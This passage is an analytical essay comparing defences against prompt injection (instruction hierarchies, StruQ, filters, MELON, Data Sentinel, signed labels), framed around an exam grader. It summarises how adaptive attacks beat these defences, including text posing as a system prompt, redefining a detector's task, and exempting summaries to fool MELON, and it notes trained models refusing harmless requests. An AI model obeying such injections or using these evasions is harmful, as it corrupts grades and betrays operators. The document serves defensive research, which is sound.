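The alternative is to leave the sentence in the essay and train the grader to ignore it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way. It ranks the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then web pages and tool results.

A model that ignored everything below the system prompt would be safe but useless, so the training needs examples of both following and rejecting lower-ranked instructions. To teach the model to follow them, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines", and placed the pieces at different ranks. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one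 were absent, or to refuse if it couldn't sensibly continue.

The training data for indirect injection came from a second model, which planted sentences in search results and was rewarded when they fooled the target model. The target model was trained to give the answer it would have given for the clean results. An exam board could build examples in the same way, by adding a request for full marks to an essay and training the grading model to give the mark it gave without the request. A signed record of a grade can't establish that the mark would be the same without the request. This training teaches the model to keep the mark the same, though only by example.

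Robustness improved by up to 63 per cent on attacks like those in training and by up to 34 per cent on kinds absent from training. Training also worked far better than describing the ranking in the system prompt, which Prompt Fencing used to explain its labels. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and Wallace and colleagues said they expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

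*StruQ* (2024) uses a simpler division, with one channel for the prompt and one for the data. Ordinary software puts each request into this form, and the model is trained to follow instructions only in the prompt channel. Its successor, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer a proper answer over a hijacked one. Shi, Zhu and colleagues left SecAlign out of their comparison because it completed too few ordinary tasks on AgentDojo. A later version, Meta SecAlign, which builds on Llama 3.3 70B, may not have this problem. In the tests for *The Attacker Moves Second*, it completed 73 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Llama itself.

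The StruQ paper reported that the defence was secure against a wide range of human-written injections, including adaptive ones, and that it made optimised injections less successful. Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's designers, later helped to run much tougher tests on it.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences. Three changed the prompt: Spotlighting, repeating the user's task after the untrusted text, and RPO, which optimises a protective prompt. Three trained the model: StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers. Four were filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, relied on information the attacker supposedly didn't have. RPO and Circuit Breakers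 are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content from the model, and the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection.

All the attacks repeated one loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best and trying again, but they differed in who or what did the proposing:

- Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to estimate which changes of token would help. The researchers used this method only on RPO.
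- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per example, and training adjusts its parameters towards whatever scored well.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- More than 500 people also competed for 20,000 dollars in prizes, and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

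The table gives the success rates of one stock attack and the search attack against two of the models on AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5-mini, stock | GPT-5-mini, search | Ordinary tasks, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
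| Repeating the task | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The stock attack never worked on GPT-5-mini, even with no defence, so a designer who tested only that attack on this model could have credited any defence with a perfect score. On Gemini, the search typically needed 13 queries to break the undefended agent, 14 to break Spotlighting and 46 to break PIGuard. PIGuard made the attacker work harder, but it also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues say that all the filters substantially reduced task completion, although the agent completed only slightly fewer tasks with PromptGuard than with no defence.

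The other five defences did no better. The Meta SecAlign paper had reported a 2 per cent success rate for AgentDojo's stock attacks, but the search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case, mostly with text disguised as a system prompt. It also succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers.

Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the software flags the text as a prompt injection. The winning attack redefined the model's task instead of telling the model to abandon it. It turned a request to judge a text's sentiment into a request to detect spam with sentiment as a clue, and the detector did not flag it.

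MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection. An attacker who knows this can say in the injected text that its instruction doesn't apply to summaries. Such attacks succeeded 95 per cent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B.

None of the twelve defences used a signature or a MAC. Data Sentinel comes closest, but its secret is a word that a model repeats, not a key that software uses to check a text. The researchers also left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios, since an injection can't change a plan that the agent made before reading it. The study is strong evidence against relying on how a model responds to labels, which Prompt Fencing and FATH both do after using their keys, but it doesn't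 show that anyone can defeat a signature check.

All four attacks also depend on feedback, since the attacker builds on injections that score slightly better than earlier ones. A nearly correct forged signature fails in the same way as a random one, so the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts.

The conditions favoured the attackers, because their search had access to the filters' confidence scores and could make hundreds of attempts. An examination candidate gets only one attempt, but could practise at home if the board used a public model and a public filter.

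### Training against an attacker that improves

Nasr and colleagues concluded from earlier work on image classifiers that training a model against attacks that a program optimises afresh as the model learns can give real robustness, at least to attacks of that type. The protection from training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't last. OpenAI's more recent work takes the first approach.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *IH-Challenge* to train GPT-5-mini to obey high-ranked instructions over lower-ranked ones. Each exercise has a high-ranked instruction, such as a rule against revealing a PIN, and a gap for a lower-ranked message. An attacking model tests messages on the current version of GPT-5-mini, revises them, and puts its final attempt in the gap. A short program then checks whether GPT-5-mini's answer obeyed the rule. Some exercises allow GPT-5-mini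 to reveal a password, so that it can't succeed by refusing whenever it sees one.

Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so the model still failed nearly one time in eight, about a third as often as before. Its score for putting the system prompt above the developer's instructions stayed at 86 per cent. It also got somewhat worse at ordinary chat, where its answers beat those of an older model, o1, 66 per cent of the time, down from 71.

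Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues also define exactly what the model should do. Let Bᵢ be the set of acceptable answers after taking account of the i highest-ranked sources, and Cᵢ the set of answers that source i asks for. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction whenever it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. This is sensible when a user requests an answer in Spanish, but it creates a problem for the essay grader. If the board's prompt specifies only a mark from 0 to 20, a request in the essay for 20 is compatible with it, so the model should grant the request under this rule. The board's criteria may exclude 20 for this essay, but the model can discover that only by grading the essay properly. The board should therefore state in its prompt that nothing in an essay may change how the grader marks it, so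 that the request clearly conflicts with the prompt.

The exercises also differ from grading because a short program can check whether an answer contains a PIN, but not whether an essay deserves a mark of 13 or 17. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues left out tasks without an objective check because a model in training might learn to fool the judge.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises the model more heavily for disobeying a source near the top. According to the paper, earlier published methods stop at three or four levels.

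In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model that learns to attack other models through self-play, and OpenAI used its injections to train GPT-5.6. According to The Hacker News (2026), an early version discovered a new kind of direct attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which presumably passes off the attacker's text as the target model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can evidently fix a vulnerability once someone has found it, but GPT-5.1 was already vulnerable before this attack was discovered, and tests that didn't include the attack could not have revealed that.

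### What developers report for current models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI added in August. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three versions, failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks written by GPT-Red. Attacks placed in content that an agent processed succeeded more often, at an average rate of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 per cent for the cheaper Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna, the fastest. Sol had the highest rate of the three, so greater capability doesn't automatically bring greater resistance.

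The model had been trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often than the 0.05 per cent figure suggests.

Results also vary with the injection's route. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, notes that the same system card gives Sol a robustness of 1.000 for attacks through connectors but 0.910 for attacks through function calls. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

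Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, shows that repeated attempts can make prompt injection much more likely to succeed. According to SuperAlign's summary, a single attempt against an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, with or without safeguards.

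Independent figures are rarer. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often at least one of 15 attacks on a model succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose parameters are public. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An operator who hosts an open model may therefore get far less protection from training than a customer of the best closed models.

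### Why these percentages don't form a ranking

It is tempting to put all these numbers in one list, with Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 per cent just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77. But the first is the chance of at least one success in 15 attacks, and the second appears to be an average over single attacks. If attacks succeeded independently, 3.77 per cent per attack would become

1 − (1 − 0.0377)¹⁵ ≈ 0.44,

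or 44 per cent within 15. This conversion isn't reliable either. By the same calculation, Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8 per cent for one attempt would reach practically 100 per cent within 200, and the measured figure was 78.6. Some situations seem to resist every attempt while others give way quickly, and no formula can recover that pattern from an average.

The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of defence. In the PromptArmor experiment, which used stock phrasings, attackers achieved 3.18 per cent of their goals against MELON, but 95 per cent of attacks succeeded when the attacker had read how MELON worked. The underlying model also matters. The search succeeded against Spotlighting 99 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47 per cent of the time on GPT-5-mini.

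In the human contest, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7 per cent) than without a defence (28.8 per cent). Spotlighting may have made the model more vulnerable, but the two groups of submissions also came from different mixes of skilled and unskilled people, some of whom had already found a method that worked. A fair comparison would use the same model, tasks, definition of success and number of attempts, and would let the attacker adapt to each defence separately.

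Percentages for signatures are even harder to place in such a list. When sign-c rejects every altered answer, the result confirms that the software checks signatures correctly. It doesn't measure how easily a model can be persuaded, because persuasive wording has no effect on a signature check.

### The three checks on the essay grader

Comparing the methods on the same six cases avoids this problem. In this comparison, the filter inspects everything that reaches the model, the hierarchy ranks the board's prompt above the article and the essay, and a gateway verifies signatures just before input reaches the model.

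| | Filter | Instruction hierarchy | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Content | Rank of the source | Proof of origin |
| Where it runs | In a separate model | Inside the grader | In ordinary software |
| Can it be exact? | No | No | Yes |
| Main cost | An extra model call, false alarms | Training, needless refusals | Managing keys, a few milliseconds |
| (a) Essay asks for full marks | May catch it | May ignore it | Passes it |
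| (b) Essay contains a forged notice | May catch it | May ignore it | Rejects forged tags, passes a notice in plain prose |
| (c) Intermediary edits the board's prompt | Probably misses it | Obeys it | Rejects it |
| (d) Candidate asks for the criteria | May block the question | May refuse | No effect |
| (e) Signed article contains an injection | May catch it | May ignore it | Passes it |
| (f) Someone replays the rehearsal prompt | Probably misses it | Obeys it | Rejects it if the signature covers the session |

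A filter probably misses the edit in (c) because a line that favours one school looks much like any other marking rule. The hierarchy does worse because it gives the altered line the board's rank, so a well-trained model follows it. In (e), the hierarchy helps only if the software presents the article as material to read. If a member of staff pasted the article into the system prompt, the planted line would have the highest rank.

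The methods also differ in who can use them. Anyone can put a filter or a gateway in front of a commercial model, but only a developer with access to the model's parameters can train it to follow an instruction hierarchy. The board has to rely on its supplier's training, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

Permissions on actions, such as those CaMeL enforces, aren't in the table because they don't assess the input. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that such permissions don't protect applications in which the model only writes text, such as a summary.

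### A signed label for a trained model

The table suggests combining signatures with a trained instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks instructions by their source, which a signature can establish. A gateway could verify each segment, assign it the role its signer is allowed to use, and let the model apply the ranking.

The best argument for ensuring that labels are correct is that training makes a false label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement because developers have trained models to give more influence to text tagged as privileged. It cites ChatInject, an attack that forges role templates to make a tool's output look more privileged than it is.

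A little arithmetic shows how much a signature could add. Let w be the share of attacks that reach the model with a trusted label, h the chance that the model obeys an attack with that label, and l the chance that it obeys one with the correct, untrusted label. The overall success rate is

S = wh + (1 − w)l.

Suppose, for illustration, that w is 10 per cent, h is 95 per cent and l is 3 per cent. Then S is 12.2 per cent, of which 9.5 points come from false labels. If signatures reduce w to zero, S falls to 3 per cent. Better training alone could not achieve this, because false labels would keep S at 9.5 per cent even if l were zero.

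However, the gain depends entirely on w, which is already close to zero when the board's own program sends the essay straight to the model in the right role. Signatures also can't correct a false label that the board has signed by mistake.

A hierarchy may also suit some of the labels poorly. The board wants the grader to accept the article's facts but not follow its instructions, and a single ranking from most to least trusted can't easily express both. Prompt Fencing's metadata can express both because it records a segment's type separately from its trust rating, but a model would need training on that distinction for the extra field to help much.

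None of the experiments described here tested signed labels on a model trained to use them. Peh's test used signed labels with models that had no training on his format, and OpenAI's tests used trained models without signatures. A useful experiment would give signed and unsigned labels to one model with hierarchy training and one without, and test each combination against an attacker who can change labels in transit and one who can only write an essay.

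If the candidate can only write an essay, his success depends on l, which remains a probability however well the signatures work. l varies with the wording he chooses, unlike the length of a key, which is fixed, and he will choose the best wording he can find. An attack developed with reinforcement learning beat StruQ using text that only sounded like a system prompt, even though the text was correctly placed in the data channel. Adding a filter would lower the success rate again, perhaps by a lot, but an attacker who can practise will look for a sentence that gets past both defences.
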